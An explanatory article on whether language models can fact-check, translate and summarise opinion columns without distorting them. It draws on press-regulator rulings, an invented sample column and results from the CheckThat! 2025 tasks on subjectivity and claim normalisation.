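# Can language models fact-check opinion writing across languages without distorting it?

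## What checking an opinion column involves

In an opinion column, a writer argues for a view instead of reporting events, and readers expect the writer to be partial. Columns still contain figures, dates, quotations and accounts of what happened, any of which can be wrong. Fact-checking a column means testing those statements against evidence and leaving the author's argument alone.

People can now hand much of this work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models also translate and summarize columns. Like a human checker, a language model can get a fact wrong. It can also present the author's opinion as fact, lose the irony, or add a political slant the author does not have. These distortions may be more common in some languages than in others.

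### Why newspapers check opinion at all

Newspapers check opinion columns mostly because regulators hold them responsible for what their columnists assert. Most British national and regional newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which enforces a code of practice. Under the code, papers may campaign and take sides, but they must "distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact". The Guardian is not a member, but its *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) contains the same clause and applies to freelancers and outside contributors as well as staff.

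IPSO's ruling in *00154-19 Stirling v The Daily Telegraph* (2019) shows how far that duty extends. A columnist arguing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal had written that the public preferred this "by some margin" to the other options pollsters offered. A reader complained that no poll showed this. The paper replied that the piece was "clearly comically polemical" and that nobody would take it for an analysis of polling. It also produced five polls and argued that various combinations of the answers supported the claim. IPSO's committee accepted that columnists may use "hyperbole, melodrama and humour", but found that the polls did not support the claim. It ordered a correction even though it thought the claim immaterial to the author's argument.

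IPSO has also protected a good deal of rhetoric. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee, in *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), describes a complaint about a columnist who called a London borough "the Islamic Republic of Tower Hamlets, a virtual Muslim monoculture". IPSO read this as an exaggerated opinion in a column full of exaggerations, not as a claim about the borough's precise population. In another case, a columnist had described scientists' adjustments to weather-station data as "wholesale corruption", and IPSO held that he was entitled to select the evidence that suited his position. On paper, Australian editors have more grounds to object to a missing fact. The Australian Press Council, in *The Statement of General and Privacy Principles* (2021), expects publishers to take reasonable steps so that opinions do not rest on significantly inaccurate material or on the "omission of key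 facts".

The New York Times sets unusually specific rules for outside writers in *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*. Writers submit an annotated copy of the essay with a source for each factual assertion, preferably a primary one. Editors concentrate on plainly verifiable facts, such as the median household income or the date a law took effect. They also check broader assertions, such as that Laos is one of the world's most corrupt countries, which may need a qualification or more precise wording. They do not print facts they cannot verify.

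An editor compares figures with their source, quotations with the speaker's exact words, and events with the record, and asks what evidence the author has for any causal claim. Quotations need more care than they seem to. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of chatbot errors compiled by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, includes a ChatGPT answer that quoted Canada's then prime minister Justin Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do."

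Checking an opinion column does not cover the author's values, predictions or irony. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact likewise does not check opinions and allows for hyperbole in political speech. But its staff also ask whether a statement may leave a misleading impression, so they still check some hyperbole.

### One column, phrase by phrase

The following column is an invention, written to show how closely these things sit together.

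> The council has squandered 40 million euros on a tram that carries 900 people a day. Rents doubled the year it opened, and we are supposed to applaud. A city that cannot house its nurses has no business buying toys.

A *checkable claim* is a statement about the world that evidence could show to be true or false. The annotation guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) also require the statement to be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for, and they exclude advice and speculation about the future. Here is the column sorted by these criteria.

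| Words | What they are | What a checker would have to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The council has … 40 million euros on a tram" | Checkable claim | Who paid, and whether the sum includes the vehicles |
| "squandered" | Judgement | Nothing to look up |
| "carries 900 people a day" | Checkable claim | People or journeys, weekdays or all days, which months |
| "Rents doubled the year it opened" | Checkable claim | New lettings or all tenancies, and the opening date |
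| The same words, placed straight after the tram | Implied causal claim | Whether the author means that the tram pushed rents up |
| "we are supposed to applaud" | Irony | Nothing, unless someone at the council did ask for applause |
| "A city that cannot house its nurses" | Judgement on top of a checkable claim | Nurses' pay against local rents, unfilled hospital posts |
| "has no business buying toys" | Judgement | Nothing; the "toys" are the tram |

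The opening sentence contains two checkable claims and a judgement, which is expressed by the main verb, "squandered". If the verb were "spent", the sentence would be an ordinary statement about a budget. The second sentence contains a checkable claim, a hint about causes and sarcasm in twelve words.

Researchers call a sentence *subjective* when it expresses its author's own view. This label doesn't determine whether the sentence needs checking, since all three sentences in the tram column are subjective and contain something to look up. *AFaCTA* (2024), a paper on using language models to help label factual claims, addresses this problem by counting a statement as a factual claim if it explicitly presents verifiable facts, even when it also expresses an opinion.

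The implied causal claim is harder, and the published standards conflict. One guideline reproduced in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) counts a causal statement only if it is explicit. Annotators who followed it would pass over the hint about rents, since the author never wrote "because". An editor with PolitiFact's question in mind would flag it, because many readers will come away thinking that the tram drove up rents. The author may only mean that the council was buying trams when it should have been worrying about housing. The sensible thing is to ask the author, but an automated system usually has only the text.

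Three further terms describe what the column does beyond stating facts. Its *frame* is the angle from which it presents the issue, set by what it stresses, what it omits and the words it chooses. Here the frame is waste. The column presents the tram as competing with housing for money and doesn't mention traffic, air quality or how new the line is. A supporter could use the same figures in a column about a city investing in its future. A *persuasion technique* is a rhetorical device that a reader can identify in the text. "Squandered" and "toys" are loaded language, and "cannot house its nurses" is probably exaggeration, combined with an appeal to sympathy for nurses. *Stance* is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a person, party or proposal, and this column is against the tram and the council. Another writer could take the same stance on the tram in a different frame, for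 example by arguing that it spoils a historic square.

### How an automated system does the same job

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow instructions, so it can answer written requests in its own words. A smaller classifier is trained for one task on examples that people have labelled, and it can only return one of those labels, such as "subjective" or "objective". Both can mislabel the tram column, but a language model can also make up a claim about the tram.

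Much of the research on automated fact-checking follows a sequence of steps set by CheckThat!, an annual competition in which research teams build systems for the same tasks. Each step can distort a column in a different way. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides what is worth checking, looks for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. Separating opinion from fact and restating claims more clearly are auxiliary tasks. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) adds writing a full article as the last step.

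**Separating claims from opinion.** The system marks which sentences express a view. If it then discards them, the 40 million euros go unchecked because the figure appears beside the word "squandered". The opposite mistake is to treat "has no business buying toys" as a factual claim, so that a later program searches for evidence on a value judgment. Alam and colleagues note that subjective sentences need extra processing to extract their claims.

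People disagree about these labels as well, and the usual measure of how much is *annotator agreement*: how often human labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. One common version, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that chance would give. Suppose two people label 100 sentences, each calls 90 of them objective, and they agree on 90. That sounds impressive, but chance alone would give agreement on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and copes with more than two labellers and with missing labels. The figure matters for judging machines because the human labels are the answer key. If trained people split over whether "a city that cannot house its nurses" is a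 fact, a program that "fails" on that sentence may only have sided with the other half.

**Extracting each claim.** The system pulls out the checkable claims and rewrites each one so that a reader can understand it alone. "The year it opened" has to become "the year the tram opened", which requires working out what "it" refers to. Turning a messy post or passage into one short, plain claim that a fact-checker could look up is called claim normalisation in the competition. A good extraction from the tram column would be "The council spent 40 million euros on the tram." A bad one would be "The council wasted 40 million euros on the tram", which presents a judgement as a checkable claim. "The tram caused rents to double" would be worse, because the system would be attributing to the author a claim they didn't make and then refuting it.

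To find evidence, the system searches for earlier fact-checks, statistics and news reports. For the 2025 competition's task on numerical claims, the organisers broke each claim into yes-or-no questions and sent those to search engines along with the claim itself. For the rents, the questions might be whether average rents doubled, in which year, and for which tenancies. A search can return figures for the wrong year, or for the country instead of the city, and that risk seems greater when the city publishes its statistics in a language that the search does not cover well. The system can also mistake a lack of results for evidence that a claim is false. In one example from the broadcasters' toolkit, the chatbot Perplexity found no coverage of an alleged event on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the event had not happened.

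**Giving a verdict.** A *verdict* is the label a checker gives a claim, which in the numerical task was true, false or conflicting. Suppose rents in the invented city rose by 90 per cent on new lettings and by 6 per cent on existing tenancies. Reasonable checkers would disagree about whether "Rents doubled" is nearly right, badly wrong or misleading, because the answer depends on which rents the author meant and how much imprecision a columnist is allowed. A political lean in the model can also affect this step most, because a borderline verdict could go either way without anyone being able to call it an error.

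The finished note has to make clear who holds each view. *Attribution* means saying whose view a statement is, and human journalists get it wrong too. A Scottish local paper once reported as fact that a leaflet about Jehovah's Witnesses made false and offensive claims, when this was the opinion of the leaflet's critics, and IPSO found against the paper. *Editorialising* means adding a judgement that the source does not contain. In one of the toolkit's examples, ChatGPT wrote that Donald Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and credited this to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. A machine-written note on the tram column could make both mistakes by reporting that experts regard the line as a poor investment when only the columnist has said so.

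**Translating or summarising.** Many systems translate a column into English before checking it, or check a summary of it, so any distortion at this stage affects every later step. Even small slips can cause it. In German, for example, a word-for-word version of "has no business buying toys" would describe a city that has no shop. Translating "nurses" as *Pflegekräfte* includes care assistants as well, which changes whose pay the checker has to compare with the rents. Replacing "squandered" with the German for "spent" keeps the facts but loses much of the column's anger. This last error is called *softening*, which means making the stance or emotion of a text weaker than in the original.

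### Three tests for any system

The steps differ, but three questions apply to a system that performs any of them on a column.

- Does it keep fact and opinion apart? "The council wasted 40 million euros on a tram" fails as a summary, because the judgement has lost its owner. "The author calls the 40 million euros a waste" passes.
- Does the author's rhetoric survive? "The author notes the cost of the tram and a rise in rents" keeps fact and opinion apart perfectly well, and nobody reading it would guess that the original was sarcastic.
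- Does it add a political slant? "In an attack on public transport, the author…" fails, since the column attacks one purchase by one council and is silent on buses. So does a note that answers the column with the environmental case for trams but would leave a column in praise of trams unanswered.

The tests can conflict. Deleting the opinion is the quickest way to keep it from passing as fact, but it fails the test of rhetoric. A summary that keeps "squandered" and "toys" without quotation marks fails the test of fact and opinion. A summary of the tram column can pass both tests by quoting the author's words and naming the author, though a one-line summary leaves little room for either.

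## Telling opinion from fact in nine languages: the CheckThat! 2025 shared task

In 2023, 2024 and 2025, CheckThat! held a separate contest on distinguishing an author's views from statements of fact. In the 2025 version, *Task 1*, systems label each sentence from a news article as subjective or objective.

Twenty-two teams entered the task. The organisers collected roughly 14,000 sentences in nine languages (Ruggeri, Muti et al., 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*). Teams received training sentences with the correct labels in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian. Greek, Polish, Romanian and Ukrainian were *zero-shot languages*, meaning that teams had no labelled examples in them and had to rely on what their systems had learned from the other five. The organisers set no Bulgarian test in 2025, so there are results for eight languages. There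 is also a "multilingual" result for a pooled test of Arabic, English, German and Italian sentences, more than half of which are Arabic.

### The labelling rules

The annotators followed rules from *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023). A sentence is subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions shape its content. Any one of five signs is enough: an explicit opinion, sarcasm or irony, an exhortation, a belittling expression, or a rhetorical figure such as hyperbole that conveys the author's view. Every other sentence is objective. Some of the paper's examples follow.

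| Sentence | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The West should arm Ukraine faster." | Subjective | Exhortation |
| "Do they really think other nations sprouted up out of the ground?" | Subjective | Rhetorical question, which counts as an opinion |
| "Do car manufacturers know how far their EVs will really go?" | Objective | Leaves the question open |
| "Frank Drake believed that the universe had to contain other intelligent beings." | Objective | Somebody else's view, with a name attached |
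| "I was definitely surprised at how emotional I felt watching the service." | Objective | The author's own feelings, on which the author is the best source |

The two questions are hard to classify, because a columnist who asks whether car makers know how far their cars will go is usually hinting that they don't.

The rule on quotations matters most for opinion writing. The label concerns only the article's author, so a sentence is objective if it openly attributes its opinion to someone else. Quotation marks are enough, even if the speaker is unnamed. This fits the test of keeping fact and opinion apart, because a reader can see whose view it is. But columnists often argue through quotations, and the rule misses this. If the tram columnist had written, "'It's a toy,' one shopkeeper told me," that sentence would be objective under the rules, although the columnist would have chosen the shopkeeper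 and the quotation to make the column's own point.

Antici and colleagues designed the labels to sort sentences for further processing. Truth doesn't come into it, so an objective sentence can be false.

### What the scores mean

The organisers ranked the teams by *macro-F1*. A plain percentage of correct answers would be misleading here. The English test set has 215 objective sentences and 85 subjective ones, so a program that calls every sentence objective is right 72 per cent of the time without having found a single opinion. Macro-F1 scores each label separately and then takes the average. For one label, the score is

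F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For "objective", the lazy program has 215 hits, 85 false alarms and no misses, which gives 430 / 515, or 0.83. For "subjective", it has no hits and scores 0. The average is 0.42.

*SmolLab_SEU at CheckThat! 2025* (Rahman, Al Amin and colleagues, 2025) reports an English classifier that mistook 25 of the 85 opinions for fact, almost three in ten, and 25 objective sentences for opinion. It scored 0.88 on the objective label and 0.71 on the subjective one, for a macro-F1 of 0.795, close to the winning English score of 0.805. The team officially entered a different model, which scored 0.733.

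The table gives the best score on each test set, taken from the results table in the overview by Ruggeri and colleagues. Their abstract swaps the Greek and Ukrainian figures. The fourth column gives the lazy program's score, calculated from the number of sentences with each label.

| Test set | Sentences (subjective) | Best macro-F1 | Calling everything objective | Agreement between annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
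| German | 347 (118) | 0.852 | 0.40 | 0.55, before discussion |
| Romanian, zero-shot | 206 (52) | 0.813 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 299 (107) | 0.810 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| English | 300 (85) | 0.805 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Multilingual pool | 1,982 (619) | 0.755 | 0.41 | |
| Polish, zero-shot | 351 (161) | 0.692 | 0.35 | One annotator |
| Arabic | 1,036 (309) | 0.688 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Ukrainian, zero-shot | 297 (78) | 0.642 | 0.42 | One annotator |
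| Greek, zero-shot | 284 (48) | 0.507 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The Greek result is worse than it looks, because opinions are so rare in that test set that calling everything objective scores 0.45. Of the thirteen teams that entered, seven scored lower than that and one scored almost the same, so in effect no team had a system that worked for Greek.

On the Polish data, Rahman and colleagues' system labelled 121 of the 161 subjective sentences as objective and made only two mistakes the other way. Its macro-F1 of 0.574 suggests a mediocre but usable system and doesn't show this imbalance. With the same error rate on an opinion column, it would label about three-quarters of the author's judgements as statements of fact.

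It is hard to say how much systems have improved since the task began. The second-best English score was 0.77 in 2023 (Pachov, Dimitrov and colleagues, *Gpachov at CheckThat! 2023*) and 0.796 in 2025. But the organisers collected new test sentences in between, which could explain so small a difference.

### Trained classifiers against prompted models

Most teams trained a classifier, usually by adjusting an existing model on the labelled sentences. A few instead prompted a language model with instructions and perhaps some examples, without further training.

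Trained classifiers won in English, in German and on the multilingual pool. The winning German classifier, by Rahman and colleagues, was built on a model trained only on German text. A prompted model won in Italian, and a combination of mostly prompted models won in Arabic and Polish.

The winning entry in Italian used a simple method. In *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025) used o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. They gave it the 14 decision rules from the corpus paper, but no labelled examples, and asked it to label each sentence and explain why. It scored 0.810 in Italian, but the same method came only tenth in English, with 0.723. The Italian runner-up was 0.003 behind, a smaller gap than a change in one sentence's label could make. Rahman and colleagues reached 0.836 on the same Italian sentences with a trained classifier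 that they had not entered.

Sahitaj and colleagues also tried two more elaborate prompts, which were less reliable. One had a model explain why a sentence might be subjective, then why it might be objective, and then pick the more convincing explanation. One test sentence reported that a man called Blanco had "established himself" early in his career while working for a production company. With the plain rules, o3-mini answered "objective". The model that argued both sides answered "subjective", reasoning that "established himself" implies success and people may differ over what counts as success. The same could be said of many ordinary verbs, so a model that has to argue that every sentence is opinion will usually find some reason to say so.

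The most useful experiment for anyone who wants a chatbot to mark the opinions in a text is in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025). The team tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on English development data with increasingly detailed prompts. When the prompt only asked whether each sentence was objective or subjective, the model scored 0.54, and two-thirds of the sentences it called subjective were objective according to the annotators. Adding a summary of the rules raised the score to 0.66, and adding six labelled examples raised it to 0.76. More elaborate methods improved it only slightly. Having two copies of the model debate and a third decide scored 0.77, and a vote among five different models scored 0.79. A trained classifier scored 0.70 on the same data and found only 39 per cent of the opinions.

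So most of the improvement came from telling the model what the annotators meant by "subjective". A newspaper would also have to give the model its own definition, which might well differ from the competition's, for instance in how it treats quotations.

For the competition, Elbouanani and colleagues used a vote between four prompted models and one trained classifier. They won in Arabic with 0.688, against 0.590 for the next team, but came tenth in Ukrainian, below the organisers' simple baseline. In *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*, Gurumurthy, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) won on the multilingual pool with a combination of trained classifiers, but their entries came last in all four zero-shot languages. They describe both prompting and trained models for those languages without making clear which produced the scores. Either way, their good result in the pool's four languages did not carry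 over to the four new ones.

These comparisons are rough. Each team could enter only one system per language and chose it based on what had looked promising on development data, so the competition never tested the same prompt against the same classifier in all eight languages.

The prompted models were also small, and far stronger ones have since appeared. Struß and colleagues did not include the task in the 2026 lab, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer models on these sentences. The nearest evidence is *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), which compares ratings of whole texts by people and GPT-5 on a scale from 0 (very objective) to 100 (very subjective). The model's ratings resembled the human ones, but not closely enough to replace them. On the related question of whether a sentence is worth checking at all, *MultiCW* (2026) reports higher scores for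 trained classifiers than for prompted models, but the prompted models were old, such as Claude 3 Haiku.

A stronger model would probably follow the 14 written rules more faithfully than o3-mini did, but how much that would raise its score depends on whether the annotators also followed the rules.

### When the annotators disagree

On the English test set, three people labelled each sentence, and their agreement was 0.43. There is a handy way to compare this with the systems' scores. If two people use the label "subjective" equally often, and one person's labels serve as the answer key for the other's, then the second person's macro-F1 is

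(1 + κ) / 2

where κ is their agreement. At 0.43 this comes to about 0.72. One English annotator marked against another would therefore score around 0.72, and the best system scored 0.805.

This suggests that the top English systems were not far from the limit of what the labels can measure. Some of their remaining errors must be sentences on which the annotators were also split. It doesn't mean the system is better than people at spotting opinions, because the answer key presumably follows the majority of three annotators, which evens out individual quirks and makes it easier to match than any one annotator's labels.

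The German test set has cleaner labels. The same three native speakers label it every year. In 2025 their agreement was 0.55, down from 0.70 the year before, so they discussed every disputed sentence until they agreed. A similar discussion raised agreement among the annotators of the original English corpus from 0.51 to 0.83. Resolving the German disagreements may partly explain the high German score, since a system cannot reliably match inconsistent labels.

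Romanian had the lowest annotator agreement of any language, 0.30, and no team had Romanian training data, yet the best Romanian score was the second highest in the competition. Rahman and colleagues point out that Romanian is related to Italian, which was among the training languages. The test set may also have been easier than the others. The organisers sampled 300 Romanian sentences, but the test set contains only 206. If they left out the 94 on which the two annotators differed, the annotators agreed on 206 of 300, or 69 per cent. The 52 sentences that both called subjective, plus half of the 94 disputed ones, would make about a third of all labels subjective, and at that rate the annotators would agree on 56 per cent by chance. That gives a kappa of (0.69 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.3, which matches the published figure. Ruggeri and colleagues do not mention dropping any sentences,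 so this is an inference. If it is right, the Romanian test contains only sentences that both annotators labelled the same way, and the high score is little evidence of how a system would handle a Romanian column.

Disagreement between human annotators does not fully explain the low scores on Greek. With an agreement of 0.36, one annotator scored against another would get about 0.68, but the best system reached only 0.507.

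Only one person labelled each of the Polish and Ukrainian test sets, so nobody knows how much a second person would have disagreed. Ruggeri and colleagues print one subjective and one objective example for each language, and the Ukrainian pair gives reason to worry about the labels. The objective example has Donald Trump saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration, and the label is correct because the sentence attributes the opinion to him. The subjective example reads, in translation, "However, the vice-chancellor believes that European regulation is not coping with this task." This sentence also attributes the opinion to someone else, like the one about Frank Drake, so under the rules it should be labelled objective.

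One example can't show how common the mistake is. If it is common, systems that followed the rules lost points. Elbouanani and colleagues put the rule about reported speech in capital letters in their prompt, and they did badly in Ukrainian. But they won in Arabic, where they found the same kind of mislabelled sentence.

Their account of the Arabic data is the best evidence that a low score may reflect the labels more than the language. No prompt or model scored above 0.55 on the Arabic development data, and scores stayed below 0.6 when they translated the sentences into English. A similar prompt scored 0.84 on the Arabic data from the 2023 competition. In the 2025 labels, they found a rallying call that spoke of "the enemy" marked as objective and an announcement of a World Cup broadcast marked as subjective. After a native speaker on the team relabelled a small part of the data, the score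 rose to 0.65.

The best scores don't rank the languages by difficulty, because the test sets differ in the number of articles they draw on (four for Romanian, 17 for Ukrainian), in who labelled them and in how disputed sentences were handled. The gap between German and Greek is too big to dismiss, but these results can't show whether a system is worse at Arabic than at Italian.

### From news sentences to columns

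As with the tram column, a sentence's label does not determine whether a fact-checker should look into it. The overview's English example of a subjective sentence is "But the state's budget is nothing like a credit card." This is an opinion, but a fact-checker could still look up relevant facts, such as who lends to the state, at what interest rate and when the money is due. The Romanian example blames the collapse of society on a lack of respect, which is a causal claim, though a vague one. The objective Polish example states that psychiatrists issued 1.4 million sick notes in 2023, and it would be just as objective if the true figure were half a million. A newspaper that checked only objective sentences would therefore miss claims like the credit card comparison, and it could print false figures if it assumed that objective sentences were true.

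The sentences also come mostly from news articles, although some of the English training data is from opinionated outlets such as *The Spectator* and *Tribune*. News articles contain far fewer opinions than columns do, so a classifier with the same error rates would be less reliable on a column when it calls a sentence objective. The English classifier that missed 25 of 85 opinions in the test set and mislabelled 25 of 215 objective sentences was wrong about 12 per cent of the sentences it called objective. If it worked equally well on a column of 30 sentences, 24 of them subjective, it would miss about seven of the opinions and correctly recognise about five of the six objective sentences. More than half of the sentences it called objective would then be the columnist's opinion.

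Another difference is that the task presents sentences without the surrounding article, which *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), by the team that won in Greek, names as a key difficulty. Sahitaj and colleagues came to a similar view after reading 20 English sentences on which annotators had disagreed. One was "What could possibly go wrong?", which is sarcastic or sincere depending on what comes before it. The sarcasm in the tram column's line about applauding is also much clearer after the sentence about the 40 million euros.

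But annotators agreed less when they had context. In a pilot study by Antici and colleagues, half of the annotators saw the surrounding article and half judged each sentence alone. Agreement was 0.38 with context and 0.53 without it. The annotators thought that seeing clearly subjective sentences nearby made people more likely to call an ambiguous one subjective. The group was small and labelled only 70 sentences, but the effect would presumably be stronger in a column, where nearly every neighbouring sentence is an opinion. The organisers chose the more repeatable method, so their annotators judged sentences without the context that a reader of the column would have.

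Tools for journalists already use this kind of classifier. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights the subjective sentences in an article and rates the whole text as objective, somewhat subjective or highly subjective. Its classifier was trained on the 2023 competition data and has an F1 of 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German. The highlighting could alert an editor to a judgement in a news report, but it would help much less with an opinion column, where it would highlight most of the text.

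## Turning an argument into claims that can be checked

After sorting opinion from fact, a system still has to extract the column's checkable claims so that a fact-checker has something to look up. Extracting them involves rewriting the author's words, which can change what the author said before fact-checking begins.

### How Claimify extracts claims

Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft describe an extraction system called Claimify in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They designed it for checking long chatbot answers, so its input is a question and its answer. They ran it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Claimify splits the answer into sentences and processes each one in three stages, with the five preceding sentences as context.

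In the selection stage, the model decides three times whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, and Claimify drops the sentence unless the model answers yes at least twice. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites it without the rest. For example, given the claim that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second", the model kept the number and deleted "mind blowing".

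The disambiguation stage handles words such as "they" or "next year" and grammar that allows two readings. The model assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the context. If they would not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. For example, it discarded a sentence that began "According to CNN" and ended by predicting that solar power could dominate the American grid within ten years, because the prediction could have been CNN's or the writer's.

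In the decomposition stage, the model splits what is left into separate claims that make sense on their own. It puts any context it infers in square brackets so readers can distinguish it from the original text.

If the model followed these rules on the tram column, the result would look roughly like this.

| Sentence | After selection | Final claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The council has squandered 40 million euros on a tram that carries 900 people a day." | "Squandered" becomes "spent" | The council has spent 40 million euros on a tram. The tram carries 900 people a day. |
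| "Rents doubled the year it opened, and we are supposed to applaud." | The applause goes | Rents [in the city] doubled in the year the tram opened. |
| "A city that cannot house its nurses has no business buying toys." | Perhaps "The city cannot house its nurses", perhaps nothing | One claim or none |

This is a decent list for a fact-checker, but the model could easily have extracted fewer claims. If it treated "rents" as ambiguous between new lettings and all tenancies, it would discard the second sentence, and nobody would check the column's most striking figure. A longer column would cause more trouble, because columnists often return to a subject after several paragraphs with a phrase such as "this folly", when the word "tram" may be more than five sentences back. A column also doesn't answer a question, so the model would lack one of the clues it uses to resolve ambiguities, unless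 the headline can replace it.

### Testing the extracted claims

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers (6,490 sentences) from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Three people, one of them a co-author, marked the sentences that contain a factual claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. That is well above the 0.43 for the English subjectivity labels, though the task is different.

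The paper measures three things. *Entailment* means that a claim must be true if the source text is true. *Coverage* means that the claims include everything verifiable and leave out everything else. To measure it, a model breaks each sentence into small pieces of information, and a second prompt is used to check which of them appear in the claims. *Decontextualization* means that a claim can stand alone. To test this, the model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and a search gathers evidence for each version. The missing context matters if the two versions get different verdicts.

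Their example is a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out the context of electric vehicles. A search might turn up Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and a checker would then call the claim false, although the original sentence was right.

The table compares Claimify with three other methods from 2024, all run on GPT-4o. The figures are percentages.

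| Method | Claims the source supports | Verifiable pieces captured | Captured pieces that are verifiable | Claims that pass the context test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 96.7 | 80.6 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 98.6 | 78.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 81.2 | 78.4 |

VeriScore makes few mistakes because it extracts little, and it misses almost half of what a checker could look up. Claimify best balances avoiding mistakes with finding checkable claims. But with Google as the search engine, adding the missing context reversed the verdict on 11.5 per cent of its claims. For another 7.9 per cent, both versions had support, but the evidence for the original claim did not support the one with context.

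GPT-4o did most of the grading as well as the extracting. Manual checks of samples mostly agreed with it, for example on 75 of 80 judgements about entailment. A bigger problem for checking a column is that the coverage figures for pieces of information leave out the 19 per cent of sentences where the model and the human annotators disagreed on whether there was anything verifiable. The sentence about nurses and toys could well fall into that group.

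### Twenty languages: the claim normalisation task

*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) describes the largest multilingual test of this step. Eighteen teams took part, and their systems had to turn each social media post into one plain claim. From four existing collections, the organisers took 28,012 posts, each paired with the claim that a fact-checking organisation had written when it checked the post. Thirteen languages had training data, ranging from 102 pairs in Tamil to 11,374 in English, and seven had none.

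The German example in the overview resembles a very short opinion column. Its author mocks "rich Germany" for having the lowest average income, the lowest pensions and "the stupidest voters". The fact-checkers' version, "Germany has the lowest average incomes and pensions", drops the sarcasm and the insult and keeps the two statements that someone could look up.

The organisers scored each claim with METEOR, a measure of how far its words overlap with those of the fact-checkers' version, the *reference*. In its original form, the score is

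10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (c / m)³)

Here P is the share of the system's words that match the reference, R is the share of the reference's words that the system found, m is the number of matching words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form. Words can also match if they share a stem or are synonyms. The second factor lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

If the reference for the tram is "The council spent 40 million euros on a tram," a system that writes "The council wasted 40 million euros on a tram" matches eight of nine words in two runs and scores 0.88. A system that writes "It cost the council €40m to build a tram" matches four of nine and scores 0.42. The first sentence scores about twice as high as the second, even though it presents an opinion as fact and the second is accurate.

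These are the best scores in each language.

| Language | Training pairs | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | 102 | 0.632 |
| Spanish | 3,458 | 0.608 |
| Thai | 244 | 0.586 |
| Portuguese | 1,735 | 0.577 |
| Indonesian | 540 | 0.565 |
| French | 1,174 | 0.527 |
| Telugu | none | 0.526 |
| Arabic | 470 | 0.504 |
| English | 11,374 | 0.457 |
| Polish | 163 | 0.407 |
| Marathi | 137 | 0.389 |
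| German | 386 | 0.386 |
| Bengali | none | 0.378 |
| Punjabi | 445 | 0.331 |
| Hindi | 1,081 | 0.328 |
| Romanian | none | 0.295 |
| Greek | none | 0.262 |
| Czech | none | 0.252 |
| Dutch | none | 0.200 |
| Korean | none | 0.134 |

The average is 0.48 with training data and 0.29 without. A good deal of that gap probably comes from copying, rather than from systems extracting claims better in languages they have trained on.

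Pramov, Ma and Patel (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, noticed that many test posts were identical or nearly identical to posts in the training data. Their system therefore found the most similar training post for each test post and reused its claim if the two were close enough. Otherwise, it used GPT-4o mini to write one. The system won seven of the thirteen languages with training data, scoring 0.586 in Thai, where the runner-up scored 0.318. In the seven languages without training data, where it had no claims to reuse, it placed between third and fifth.

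Reusing an earlier fact-check of the same post is sensible in a newsroom, since people share the same false stories repeatedly. But it is little evidence of how well a system would handle a newly written column, which has no duplicate. Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), who won in all seven of those languages, mostly had five methods each write a claim, then chose the one closest in meaning to the average of the five (*dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025*). On English development data, one of their models, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.26 with instructions alone, 0.59 with ten similar examples in the prompt, and 0.43 when they removed duplicated posts from the pool of examples.

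The ranking of the languages is also shaky. Anikina and colleagues attribute the low German scores partly to references written in the wrong language or based on pictures the systems weren't given. In Thai, models prompted without examples never scored above 0.07, possibly because Thai doesn't put spaces between words, and a scorer that splits text at spaces would treat a whole phrase as one word.

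### What word overlap cannot see

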